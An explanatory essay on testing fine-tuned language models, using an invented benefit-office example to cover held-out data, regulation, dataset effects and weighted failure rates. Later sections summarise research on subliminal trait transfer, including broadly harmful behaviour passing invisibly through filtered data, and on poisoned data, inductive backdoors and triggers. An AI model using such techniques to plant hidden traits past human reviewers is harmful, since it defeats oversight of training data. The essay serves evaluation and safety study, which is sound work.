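# Testing a trained model: what examples, error analysis and held-out data establish

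## Training data, trained models and the claims to be tested

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, such as an X-ray into a diagnosis or a question into an answer. Its behaviour depends on numbers called parameters. A language model can have many billions of them. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers using examples called the training set. Developers put a great deal of work into the training set because mistakes in the examples tend to reappear in the outputs. But an inspector can read every example, find nothing wrong, and still not know how the model will respond to an input that is not among them. To find out, someone has to run the model on other inputs and judge the results.

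In an invented example, a housing-benefit office, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent, wants a language model to answer questions from the public. Its staff gather 5,000 pairs of questions and answers, and experts in benefit rules check every pair. An engineer then fine-tunes an existing language model on these pairs, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. The model had already been trained for much longer on general text, which gave it its grammar and whatever information it has about rents and tribunals.

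Of the questions the model will receive, 80% are routine (how to report a change of address, for example), 15% concern appeals against a decision and 5% are urgent. Together, these questions are the target population, meaning all the inputs the model will receive in the use that a claim covers.

### What training lowers

Training uses a measure of how wrong an output is, called the loss. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token in the experts' answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The algorithm computes the loss on a handful of pairs and works out for each parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves all the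 parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next handful. After a few passes through the 5,000 pairs, the model gives the experts' wording a much higher probability than it did at the start.

The quantity that has fallen is an average over the pairs. Write θ for the parameters, x for a question, y for its correct answer, ℓ for the loss on one pair and n for the number of pairs. The average loss on the sample is

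S(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ(θ; x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(θ; xₙ, yₙ)]

with n = 5,000. The office cares about a different average, the expected loss over the target population:

R(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

where E stands for the average over questions drawn at random from everything the public will ask. The University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of course notes, defines generalisation error in this way, as the expected loss on a random future example. A model generalises well when that error is low.

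The same formulas work for any measure of loss. Let ℓ be 1 when an answer is wrong or unacceptable and 0 otherwise, and R becomes the failure rate, the share of inputs on which the model fails. For the office it splits by kind of question:

R = 0.80 × (failure rate on routine questions) + 0.15 × (failure rate on appeals) + 0.05 × (failure rate on urgent questions)

A model that handled every routine and appeals question well and got every urgent one wrong would have a failure rate of 5%.

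No training procedure could compute R, because people have not yet asked most of the questions. Training lowers S and usually lowers R somewhat, but we cannot tell from S how far R has fallen. In the extreme case, a program could store the 5,000 pairs and look up the answer whenever a question matched one of them exactly. It would make no errors on the training set but could not answer a question that was phrased differently.

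A less artificial example, from the University of Edinburgh notes, fits a flat line and then a sloped line to the same data points. The sloped line can never do worse on those points, even if they are random noise, because a flat line is a sloped line with a slope of zero. The error on the training points keeps falling as the order of the curve (roughly, the number of bends it may have) increases. On new points, the fifth-order curve has the lowest error, and the ninth-order curve shows clear signs of overfitting, which means it follows the noise in the training points so closely that it predicts new ones badly.

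A little algebra gives the direction of the gap. Suppose, generously, that the 5,000 pairs are a random draw from the target population. Let θ̂ be the parameters with the lowest sample loss, which is where training is heading, and θ* the parameters with the lowest expected loss, which nobody knows. On any sample S(θ̂) is at most S(θ*), because no parameters have a lower sample loss than θ̂. The sample had no influence on θ*, so over many possible samples S(θ*) averages out at R(θ*). And R(θ*) is at most R(θ̂), because no parameters have a lower expected loss than θ*. Hence

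average of S(θ̂) ≤ R(θ*) ≤ average of R(θ̂)

So the training loss of a fully trained model is, on average, no higher than its loss over the target population, and it is usually lower. Real training runs often stop before reaching the minimum, so the inequality is not guaranteed for them, but training still tends to make the training loss lower than the population loss.

### Training, validation and test sets

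Scoring the model on examples that had no part in setting its parameters avoids this problem. The parameters are then already fixed, as θ* was in the algebra, so the average loss on the new examples is an unbiased estimate of R. It is too high on some draws and too low on others, but right on average. A confidence interval expresses how far a single score may be off. The estimate is unbiased only if the new examples come from the target population. The University of Edinburgh notes call that a big assumption, "which is usually wrong, because the world will change".

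One set of held-out examples is usually not enough, because developers rarely train only one model. The office's engineer might try three base models and several training lengths, then keep the version that scores best on a validation set, which can be reused for as many comparisons as needed. The winner's validation score is no longer a fair estimate of how it will perform on new examples, because some versions do well by luck and picking the top score favours them. The engineer therefore also needs a test set of examples used neither to train the model nor to choose it, and opens it only after the choice. The University of Cambridge's *Evaluating AI Models*, a guide for researchers, compares scoring a model on its own training data to seeing the exam questions ahead of time.

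There is no general rule for how much data should go into each set. Many papers use 80% for training and 10% for each of the other two sets, but the University of Edinburgh notes say that no fixed set of percentages has any real justification. The test set has to be large enough to give the precision that the claim requires.

With a fine-tuned language model, the office controls how its own data is split, but it cannot check the web text on which a company trained the base model. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt counts this among the main ways language models differ from the earlier systems on which the field developed its testing habits. A question in the office's test set that is absent from the 5,000 pairs may still have appeared, with its answer, on a public advice page that the company collected.

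The word "validation" also has two meanings. In medical-device regulation it means confirming that a finished product does what its specification promises. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, acknowledges that AI developers use the word for data curation or model tuning. A supplier who tells the office that a model "has been validated" could mean either. European law follows the developers' usage. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines validation data as data used to evaluate a trained system and tune its settings, and these may be part of the training set. It defines testing data as data used for "an independent evaluation" that confirms the expected performance before release.

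### Claims about data and claims about models

The office can claim that its 5,000 pairs are accurate (each answer states the rules correctly), complete (no part of the rules is missing), consistent (no two pairs give different answers on the same facts) and documented (a record shows who wrote and checked each pair, and under which year's rules). Experts can settle all four claims by reading, before any model exists.

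Reading the training data cannot establish a model's failure rate. Suppose two engineers train on the same 5,000 pairs but start from different base models, or one trains for ten times as long as the other. The two models can have very different failure rates, even though everything true of the data for one is true for the other. The data can still give a useful reason to expect a low failure rate, and a test then shows whether that expectation was right.

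*Article 10* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets the rules for data in high-risk systems. Training, validation and testing sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. *Article 15*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the system itself to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and its instructions for use must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it. A company with faultless datasets could therefore meet Article 10 and still breach Article 15 if its system were inaccurate. *Article 9*, also in the Commission's text, requires testing before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has already defined.

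The drafters wrote in Recital 67, part of the Act's explanatory preamble (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), that high-quality data plays a vital role in ensuring performance. They still required evidence of both data quality and performance. Article 10 also covers systems that involve no training, but its quality rules then apply only to the testing data. This makes sense because a test set full of wrong reference answers (the answers recorded as correct) would make any system's score unreliable, however the system was built.

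None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them in July 2026. The rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in service by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the benefit office were in the EU, it might still fall outside the high-risk rules, because Annex III covers systems that authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential benefits, and a model that only answers general questions may not count.

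American regulators reached a similar separation through non-binding guidance. In MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021), the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, jointly set out ten principles for AI in medical devices. The FDA's *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* page now presents a successor from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), an association of national regulators. In separate principles, IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) recommends representative datasets, independence between training and test sets, and performance testing under clinically relevant conditions, independently of the training data.

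Training and test sets can be dependent even if no example appears in both. IMDRF tells developers to consider every source of dependence, including shared patients, sites and data collection methods. The law firm King & Spalding, summarising FDA guidance, reports that test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply training or tuning data. The same reasoning applies to the benefit office. If a tenant sent two letters about the same dispute, and one went into the training set and the other into the test set, the test would partly measure how well the model had learned that tenant's case.

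IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) distinguishes the model, a mathematical construct, from the device that contains it. Data collection and model building concern the model, while later steps concern the whole device. The office's public will likewise use a whole service, which includes a web page, perhaps a search function, and a member of staff who may or may not read the answers before they go out. The distinction matters to anyone buying such a system because a test of the model alone doesn't cover those other parts.

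### Five claims about one model

Suppose that the engineer has finished, and the head of the office has to tell the councillors who pay for the system what they are getting. There are at least five things that the head of the office might want to say:

1. The model can answer questions of this kind.
2. It fails on a known share of them.
3. We know what causes the failures.
4. It will do as well next month as it does now.
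5. It never makes one particular dangerous error, for instance telling a tenant who faces eviction to ignore a letter from the court.

These claims are about different things, though they are easy to confuse in conversation ("we've tested it and it works"). The claim that the model can answer such questions is about what is possible, and it leaves open how often that happens. The failure rate is an average over the target population, so it depends on the mix of routine, appeals and urgent questions as well as on the model. A claim about causes implies that removing the cause would change the failures. Next month's questions do not exist yet and may differ from today's, a problem called distribution shift. "Never" covers every question that anyone could send, however rare or oddly worded.

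Establishing one of these claims doesn't establish the others. A model with a failure rate of 1% can still make the dangerous error in some of those failures. An office may know the precise failure rate without knowing the cause, or know exactly why the model gets appeals wrong without knowing how often it does.

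## Why a good dataset can produce a bad model

Adding training material on a subject can lower a model's scores in that subject. In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a small open model on Dolly-15k, a general collection of about 15,000 instructions and responses, and another copy on Dolly-15k plus question-and-answer pairs about one subject. They then gave both copies the same tests in that subject. Twelve methods generated the added pairs from textbooks and similar material, or from web pages for general knowledge. Some methods simply asked a language model such as Claude Opus 4.6 to write questions about a book, while others used software agents that worked through the material in chunks.

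The table gives average test scores in per cent. Each range covers the twelve methods.

| Subject | Llama-3.1-8B, general data only | Llama-3.1-8B, with added pairs | Qwen2.5-7B, general data only | Qwen2.5-7B, with added pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 15.1 | 27.4 to 36.5 | 57.8 | 41.9 to 64.8 |
| Medicine | 20.4 | 29.9 to 36.1 | 36.3 | 29.1 to 43.8 |
| Law | 69.5 | 69.8 to 76.4 | 74.5 | 56.5 to 77.2 |
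| Maths | 11.7 | 5.8 to 11.0 | 23.6 | 17.8 to 25.5 |
| Science | 13.2 | 3.1 to 9.3 | 27.9 | 19.8 to 26.8 |
| General knowledge | 67.1 | 47.4 to 52.9 | 77.7 | 75.9 to 78.2 |

Every set of finance, medicine or law pairs raised the score of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in that subject. But every set of science pairs lowered its science score, and every set of general-knowledge pairs lowered its general-knowledge score by at least 14 points. Across both models, all six subjects and all twelve methods, the added pairs raised the score in 58 of 144 cases.

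Nobody checked each of these pairs as the benefit office's experts checked theirs, so one might blame errors in the pairs. That can't be the whole explanation. Both models received the same finance pairs, errors included. The pairs helped Llama with all twelve methods and harmed Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with ten of them. (Qwen started from a much higher score, so it had more to lose.)

The copies differed in both the added data and the amount of training, though Liang and colleagues treat the data as the only difference and attribute the losses to it. The methods produced between 2,480 and 352,663 science pairs, and Llama's four lowest science scores all followed training on more than 50,000. The experiment shows that adding the pairs caused the losses, but not how much was due to their content and how much to their number. The tables also give only one score for each combination, with no error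 bars.

It isn't clear what Llama lost in science. Two of the science tests, MMLU-STEM and GPQA, offer four options per question, so a model that knew no science would score about 25% if it always picked an option at random. After training on Dolly-15k alone, Llama scored 25.3 on MMLU-STEM and 14.1 on GPQA. With science pairs added, it scored between 5.6 and 17.3 on MMLU-STEM and between 2.9 and 11.1 on GPQA. Scores far below 25% suggest that many outputs contained no option the grader could recognise.

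The general-knowledge result supports this reading. The copy of Llama trained on Dolly-15k alone scored 67.1 on that test, which covers the same science subjects among many others. One likely reason is that each question followed five worked examples, which showed the expected form of answer.

Some of the finance gain may also come from learning the form of the answers. Two methods that each produced only 249 finance pairs raised Llama's score to 29.3 and 30.3, while a method that produced 111,774 raised it to 31.4. Such a small difference is hard to explain if the pairs worked mainly by teaching finance. A real loss of knowledge is a more plausible explanation for the fall in general-knowledge scores, because they stayed well above guessing and the worked examples showed the model what form to use. Someone would have to read the outputs to be sure.

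### Predicting a dataset's effect before training

Training a model to find out whether a dataset helps is expensive, so researchers look for a score they can compute from the data alone. Liang and colleagues tested 18 such scores. For each subject, they took between 8 and 14 public datasets, fine-tuned three base models on each and tested the resulting models. They calculated the correlation between the datasets' scores and the models' test results. A correlation of 1 means that the results rise in a straight line with the score, 0 means that there is no linear relation, and a negative correlation means that higher scores tend to go with worse models.

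Their own proposal, the Distributional Alignment Score, did best overall. It measures how closely a dataset resembles a reference dataset on the same subject. A program turns each example into a list of 4,096 numbers that reflects its content, and a function k gives the similarity of any two lists as a number between 0 and 1. For a candidate dataset A and a reference dataset B, the distance D satisfies

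D² = (average k within A) + (average k within B) − 2 × (average k between A and B)

and the score is −D, so a closer match scores higher. Averaged over the three models, its correlation with test results was 0.86 in maths, 0.77 in medicine, 0.72 in science and 0.68 in general knowledge. In finance and law the correlations were much weaker.

None of the other 17 scores was reliable across subjects. Superfiltering, which compares the losses of a weak and a strong model on each example, had the highest correlation in finance (0.67) but was almost useless in maths and science. Some scores' correlations changed sign from one subject or model to another, so using them to choose datasets would sometimes have favoured the worse ones. The finance comparison had only eight datasets, and with so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even Superfiltering's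 correlation there could therefore be due to chance.

The maths result is a good argument for using such scores, because someone choosing among those ten datasets would do far better with the Distributional Alignment Score than without it. But only three of the ten were about maths and the rest were general collections, so a score could do well just by telling maths from everything else. That would not help the benefit office, which would be comparing sets of pairs that are all about housing benefit. The score also measures resemblance to the reference dataset, not whether the answers are true, so a set of fluent wrong answers might score about as well as a set of right ones.

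A much simpler score did well in another comparison. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, took two large instruction datasets and sorted the examples by four properties in turn. They cut each ordering into three parts with about the same number of tokens and fine-tuned two base models separately on each part, which made 48 runs. The most consistent predictor was the response ratio, the length of the answer divided by the length of the prompt. Training on the third with the highest ratios gave the lowest perplexity on the validation set. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. At a perplexity of 5, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.)

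Similarity in meaning between prompt and answer looked just as useful in one of the datasets. In the other, FLAN, training on the middle third of examples by similarity worked better than training on the top third. Necula and colleagues found that almost half of the examples with the highest response ratios were in that middle third. When they removed those examples, the middle third lost its advantage. A score can therefore predict well on one dataset only because it correlates with something else, and then fail on the next.

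The response ratio may have the same weakness. Each run happened only once, on a tenth of the training data, and when a language model graded the trained models' answers, the thirds mostly scored too close together to tell apart. The length of an answer also doesn't depend on whether it is right. A one-line reply that gives the deadline for an appeal has a low response ratio but may be exactly what a tenant needs. Necula and colleagues themselves advise against using any single score as a universal filter.

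Careful selection by people doesn't guarantee a gain either. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models from twelve base models and ten datasets. With 1,000 examples from each dataset, the carefully curated LIMA brought little improvement compared with Alpaca and UltraChat, which are mostly machine-written. The base model's perplexity on the training data best predicted the improvement. Examples to which the model already assigned fairly high probability helped most, and this mattered more than whether their content resembled the test questions. But perplexity depends on the model as well as the text, so an inspector can't compute it from the dataset alone.

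Even when every question and final answer stays the same, the rest of the text can help one model and harm another. Langner, Pihulski and colleagues (*What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?*, 2026) took 22,571 Polish problems in science, maths and programming, each with written-out reasoning, and prepared four versions that differed only in that reasoning: the original, a summary, a version in childlike language and a very long one. They fine-tuned two models, with 8 billion and 11 billion parameters, on each version. The long version raised the larger model's score on held-out problems of the same kind from 62.4% to 70.1%. It slightly lowered the smaller model's score on those problems and cut its average over all the tests from 49.4% to 34.9%.

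The best predictors also differed by model size. For the larger model, repetitive text went with success on a test of hard logical problems, with a rank correlation (which compares the two orderings) of a perfect 1.0. For the smaller model, the same correlation was 0.11, and the best predictor on average was the similarity in meaning between question and reasoning. Langner and colleagues conclude that one can judge reasoning data before training, as long as one adjusts the measures to the model's size.

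That conclusion rests on very few datasets. Four datasets have only 24 possible orderings, so a measure unrelated to the results has a 1 in 24 chance of matching their order perfectly. Six of the 108 correlations in the main table are perfect, and chance alone would produce four or five.

If someone found a score that always ranked datasets correctly, the office could use it to decide which set of pairs to try first, which would save time and money. The office still wouldn't know the model's failure rate, because the best of several datasets can produce a poor model. In the Polish study, the smaller model got 63% of the held-out problems wrong even with the dataset version that worked best for it.

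### Data that fits neither the use nor the model

A dataset can be accurate and still differ from what people will ask the model. For example, training on FLAN, a collection of older language-processing tasks, lowered most of the scores that Harada and colleagues measured. The main exception was the score on Natural Questions, a test that uses the same kind of question as part of FLAN.

The office's own pairs could cause this problem. Experts tend to write clear questions that contain all the relevant facts, while a tenant may write only "they've stopped my money again". If all 5,000 questions are complete and every answer is final, a model trained on them will learn to answer at once, even where an adviser would first ask when the payments stopped and whether a letter had come. An expert who reads the pairs will find nothing to correct, because the problem is the absence of incomplete messages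 like the tenant's. In the notation of the previous section, training has lowered S, the average loss over the pairs, but R depends on the messages the public sends.

Another possibility is that the data suits the use but not the base model. One method in *DataPrep-Bench* produced just 389 law pairs. Training on them together with Dolly-15k raised Llama's law score from 69.5 to 73.5 but cut Qwen's from 74.5 to 56.5. Results usually differ less than this. Harada and colleagues found that datasets had broadly similar effects on different base models, especially models from the same family, but that two datasets that worked well together in one model could work against each other in another. If the office's engineer tries three base models, a good result with one is some evidence about the other two, but each still needs its own test.

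Training settings can also undo careful work on the data. Langner and colleagues list a sequence length of 8,192 tokens for training, but the examples in their long version averaged more than 10,000. Training software commonly cuts off examples at such a limit. If it did so here, many of the long examples lost their final answers, even though those answers were present and correct in the dataset. The larger model still improved, but the smaller one got worse, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much of its drop in score came from the way the examples were written and how much from the cutoff.

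### Loss of earlier abilities

Fine-tuning adjusts the same parameters that hold everything the model learned before. Researchers call the resulting loss of older abilities catastrophic forgetting, and a little algebra explains how it comes about. Let L be the model's loss on some earlier ability, such as answering in Polish, and let η be the size of a training step. Write ∇S for the gradient of S, the direction in which the loss on the 5,000 pairs rises fastest, and ∇L for the same thing for L. A training step moves the parameters by −η∇S. To a first approximation, the earlier loss then changes by

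change in L ≈ −η × (∇L · ∇S)

where the dot stands for the product that is positive when two directions broadly agree and negative when they broadly conflict. If they agree, the model gets better at Polish while it learns about housing benefit. If they conflict, it gets worse. Since S contains no Polish examples, nothing in the training corrects the damage, and the training loss goes on falling as if all were well.

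In the Polish study, the smaller model's overall score hid such a loss. Training on the original reasoning raised its overall score on held-out problems from 31.6% to 37.4%. Its science score rose from 47.9% to 61.6%, but its programming score fell from 13.8% to 2.0%, although 17% of the training examples were about programming. Its score on hard logical problems in English fell from 17.2% to 9.4%. Training on the same examples nearly doubled the larger model's programming score. So a model can get worse at a skill even when the training set includes examples of it, and whether this happens depends partly on the model.

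An obvious remedy is to add examples of the earlier abilities to S, so that losing them raises the training loss. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) recommends mixing in harmless text that the model itself produced, from the start of training, and finds that this preserves abilities. But an engineer can only mix in examples of abilities that somebody has thought of, and the office's experts, reading pairs about benefit rules, have no particular reason to think of Polish.

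### Correct facts that are new to the model

For *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues tested which factual questions a model could already answer. They then fine-tuned it on datasets of equal size with different shares of facts it did not know, always giving the correct answer. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about other facts, including some it had been able to answer before. Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm, because by then the model had fitted most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones.

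A plausible explanation is that such examples train a habit as well as a fact. At the start of training the model has no basis for the answer, but training rewards it for stating the answer confidently. The office's pairs would contain many facts like this, such as rent limits that the government set after the base model's training ended. Even if every figure were right, the model could become more inclined to invent a figure for a district that none of the pairs mentions.

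Harada and colleagues later found that data with low perplexity helps most, which fits this account but doesn't confirm it. Perplexity also depends on style and format, so a familiar fact in an unusual style can have high perplexity. Models can also learn the wrong thing from correct examples that contain negations. *Shared SFT Lessons* cites work by Mayne and colleagues (2026) in which models failed to learn negations in their training data. That is a risk for any pair meant to teach that tenants do *not* have to do something.

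### Traits that pass from one model to another

So far a sufficiently alert reader could at least have suspected the trouble. In subliminal learning there may be nothing in the text to notice. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025, in *Subliminal Learning*. The experiment, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets it out, has four steps:

1. Researchers give a language model, the teacher, some trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
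2. They collect the teacher's responses to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on those requests and responses.
4. They ask the student about the trait.

A student model trained on a teacher model's responses often picks up the teacher's trait, even after researchers remove every response that refers to it. In the best-known case, students trained on number lists from a teacher that favoured owls named the owl as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Cloud and colleagues also found that students picked up broadly harmful behaviour from a teacher's numbers, even after numbers with bad associations were filtered out.

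The effect is most consistent when teacher and student start from the same model, and a theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps to explain why. For a squared-error loss the reasoning is short. Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters and θ₀ + d the teacher's, where d is a small change that produced the trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training requests respond to small changes in the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. One training step on those outputs moves the student's parameters by η × JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. To see whether this is a move towards the teacher, take the product of the step with d:

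d · (η × JᵀJd) = η × |Jd|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the requests are about. If the student starts from a different model than the teacher did, a different matrix replaces Jᵀ and the argument fails.

The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. It also concerns a teacher whose parameters have changed, whereas a teacher that is only instructed to love owls has the same parameters as the student. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the instruction acts much like adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. Training on the teacher's outputs gives the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it produced the data,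 the student picked up almost none of the trait.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested ordinary sentences, which are closer to a benefit office's answers than lists of numbers are. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals and asked it to paraphrase them faithfully. One version of the model had an instruction to love a certain animal and another had none. A second language model discarded any paraphrase that changed the original meaning. The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases from each version and asked them about their favourite animals.

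Copies trained on a dolphin-loving model's paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than copies trained on neutral paraphrases. For eagles, the difference was 11.1 points. The researchers also had the dolphin-loving model paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins. Training on those paraphrases raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. Neutral paraphrases of the same insults made no significant difference, so the copies did not choose dolphins merely because they had trained on so much text about them.

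The effect varied among the five animals in the experiment. The difference was less than three points for elephants and wolves, and it was not statistically significant for owls. The researchers read the suspicious paraphrases, but no human checked whether the paraphrases were faithful in general. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) raises a doubt about all experiments of this type. A student that names dolphins more often may have acquired the teacher's preference for them, or only a tendency to mention them.

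Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on a particular way of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in the model's weight matrices. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W. The rank is the number of columns in B, which limits how complicated the change can be. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts only 64,000. This makes LoRA far cheaper, and many commercial services use it.

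In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning in open models was weak at very low LoRA ranks, rose to a peak as rank increased, and then declined. It disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. At the rank where the effect was strongest, a Qwen model trained with its usual system prompt named wolves in 50.4% of answers, up from 8.9% before training, but in only 12.9% when tested without that prompt. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with LoRA training.

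By contrast, *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as general, based on the theorem by Cloud and colleagues and on demonstrations with seven new tasks. The new tasks show that the effect isn't limited to lists of numbers, but they don't show whether it survives full fine-tuning. The theorem covers full fine-tuning, but only for a single small step, and it allows for an effect too small to notice.

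Failures to find the effect also need some caution. Nief and colleagues saw none in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, used the 8-billion-parameter version, also with low-rank training, and got students that named the target animal almost every time.

The evidence so far supports the claim about low-rank training for the open models in these experiments. The claim is unresolved for OpenAI's models, which gave the strongest and most regular results, because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The dispute matters less to a buyer than it may seem, because an effect that occurs only with the cheapest and most convenient method will still occur often.

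The office's risk depends on where its pairs came from. If people wrote the answers, there was no teacher model to pass on a trait. If staff had a language model draft them and the engineer then fine-tuned the same model, the main conditions for passing on a trait are in place, and the experts would not detect that trait by checking every pair. Hadley and Gultepe give a reason why reading the pairs may never be enough. When they added random noise to the parameters of both teacher and student, the effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in the other. Noise should have weakened the effect if the trait travelled through associations of meaning, such as a cat-lover favouring the number nine. They conclude that accidental connections inside the model, which a human reader cannot see, carry much of the signal.

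Human authorship may not fully protect a dataset either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* describes a technique by Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) in which a model with a trait scores existing examples without writing any, and the resulting selection carries the trait. An office that let a language model pick the best 5,000 pairs from a larger pile would be doing something similar, though presumably with a less unusual model.

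### Broad changes from narrow data

Harmless data from human sources can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to answer questions about birds using outdated names from the work of John James Audubon, a 19th-century naturalist. Afterwards the model sometimes behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. For example, it cited the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, training on insecure computer code produced generally harmful behaviour, but there the examples themselves were faulty.

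The examples fit more than one lesson. Learning either "use old names for birds" or "speak like someone from the 1800s" makes the old names more probable and so lowers the training loss, and nothing in the data favours the narrower lesson. (A later section discusses this problem, called underspecification.) The office's 5,000 pairs are ambiguous in a similar way. They all explain the rules from the office's point of view, so a model might learn the rules or learn to take the office's side. The difference would show when a tenant asked whether a decision against them was fair.

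Mixing in ordinary data helps to preserve a model's earlier abilities, but it may not protect the model from poisoned data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned data can make its effect stronger. In one of the paper's experiments, which concerns birds, a common first name precedes every question. Examples with the name Michael belong to the poisoned part of the data, and examples with names such as James or Alice belong to the clean part, which in one version gives the modern names of the same birds.

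Some researchers now try to predict such side effects from the data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), a language model reads a dataset and lists the changes in behaviour that fine-tuning on it would most likely cause, including changes on prompts unrelated to the data. Each prediction must be specific enough to test and cite a feature of the dataset as its reason. The office's experts could draw up a similar list while they check the pairs. The engineer would then need test questions for every item, and some unrelated to housing in case the list had missed something.

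## Choosing examples that represent the intended use

Suppose the engineer shows the fine-tuned model to the councillors by typing in ten questions, and it answers all ten well. This proves that the model can answer such questions, just as one dangerous answer would disprove the claim that it never gives one. Both conclusions hold however the engineer chose the questions. But an estimate of how often the model will fail in public use depends on how those ten questions relate to the ones the public will send, which nobody has established.

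To estimate a failure rate from a sample, the evaluator has to know each question's chance of being sampled, and that chance has to be above zero for every question in the population.

### Drawing the sample

The office must first define the target population precisely enough to settle doubtful cases, such as messages from landlords or messages in Polish. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI evaluators, advises evaluators to set the scope before they run a test and to acknowledge what the scope excludes. It also recommends test conditions close to those of real use. If tenants will type to the model on their phones, the test messages should resemble messages typed on a phone.

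The office then needs a list to draw from, which statisticians call a sampling frame. Next year's messages don't exist yet, so the nearest substitute is an archive of last year's. An email archive leaves out everyone who phoned or came to the counter, and some of them did so because they find writing hard. Their questions can't be selected, so the office would learn nothing about them from even a very large sample. The office also has to remove from the list any message used in the 5,000 training pairs.

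For a simple random sample, a program numbers the messages and picks 400 with a random number generator, so every message has the same chance of being picked. For a stratified sample, staff sort the messages into groups, called strata, and the program draws a set number from each. Staff should sort the messages before the model answers any of them, so that its failures can't influence the grouping. They also record every message they leave out and why.

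*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed list of questions, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. The margin of error is wider for generalised accuracy, because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. The office wants to know the generalised accuracy, but the larger population has to be the questions the public sends. If experts had made up the 400 questions, the score would instead estimate how well the model does on questions those experts might make up.

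### The weighted failure rate

A simple random sample of 400 would contain only about 20 urgent questions, too few to measure performance well where a wrong answer does the most harm. The office therefore draws 200 routine, 100 appeal and 100 urgent questions. Experts judge 36 of the answers to be failures. A later section covers mistakes in the experts' judgments.

| Stratum | Share of all questions (W) | Tested (n) | Failures | Failure rate (p) | W × p |
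|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 200 | 6 | 3% | 2.4% |
| Appeals | 15% | 100 | 10 | 10% | 1.5% |
| Urgent | 5% | 100 | 20 | 20% | 1.0% |
| All | 100% | 400 | 36 | | 4.9% |

The raw failure rate is 36/400, or 9%. It is too high as an estimate for the public's questions, because a quarter of the test questions were urgent and only 5% of the public's are. The weighted rate corrects this by putting the measured failure rates into the earlier formula for R:

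weighted rate = (0.80 × 0.03) + (0.15 × 0.10) + (0.05 × 0.20) = 0.024 + 0.015 + 0.010 = 0.049

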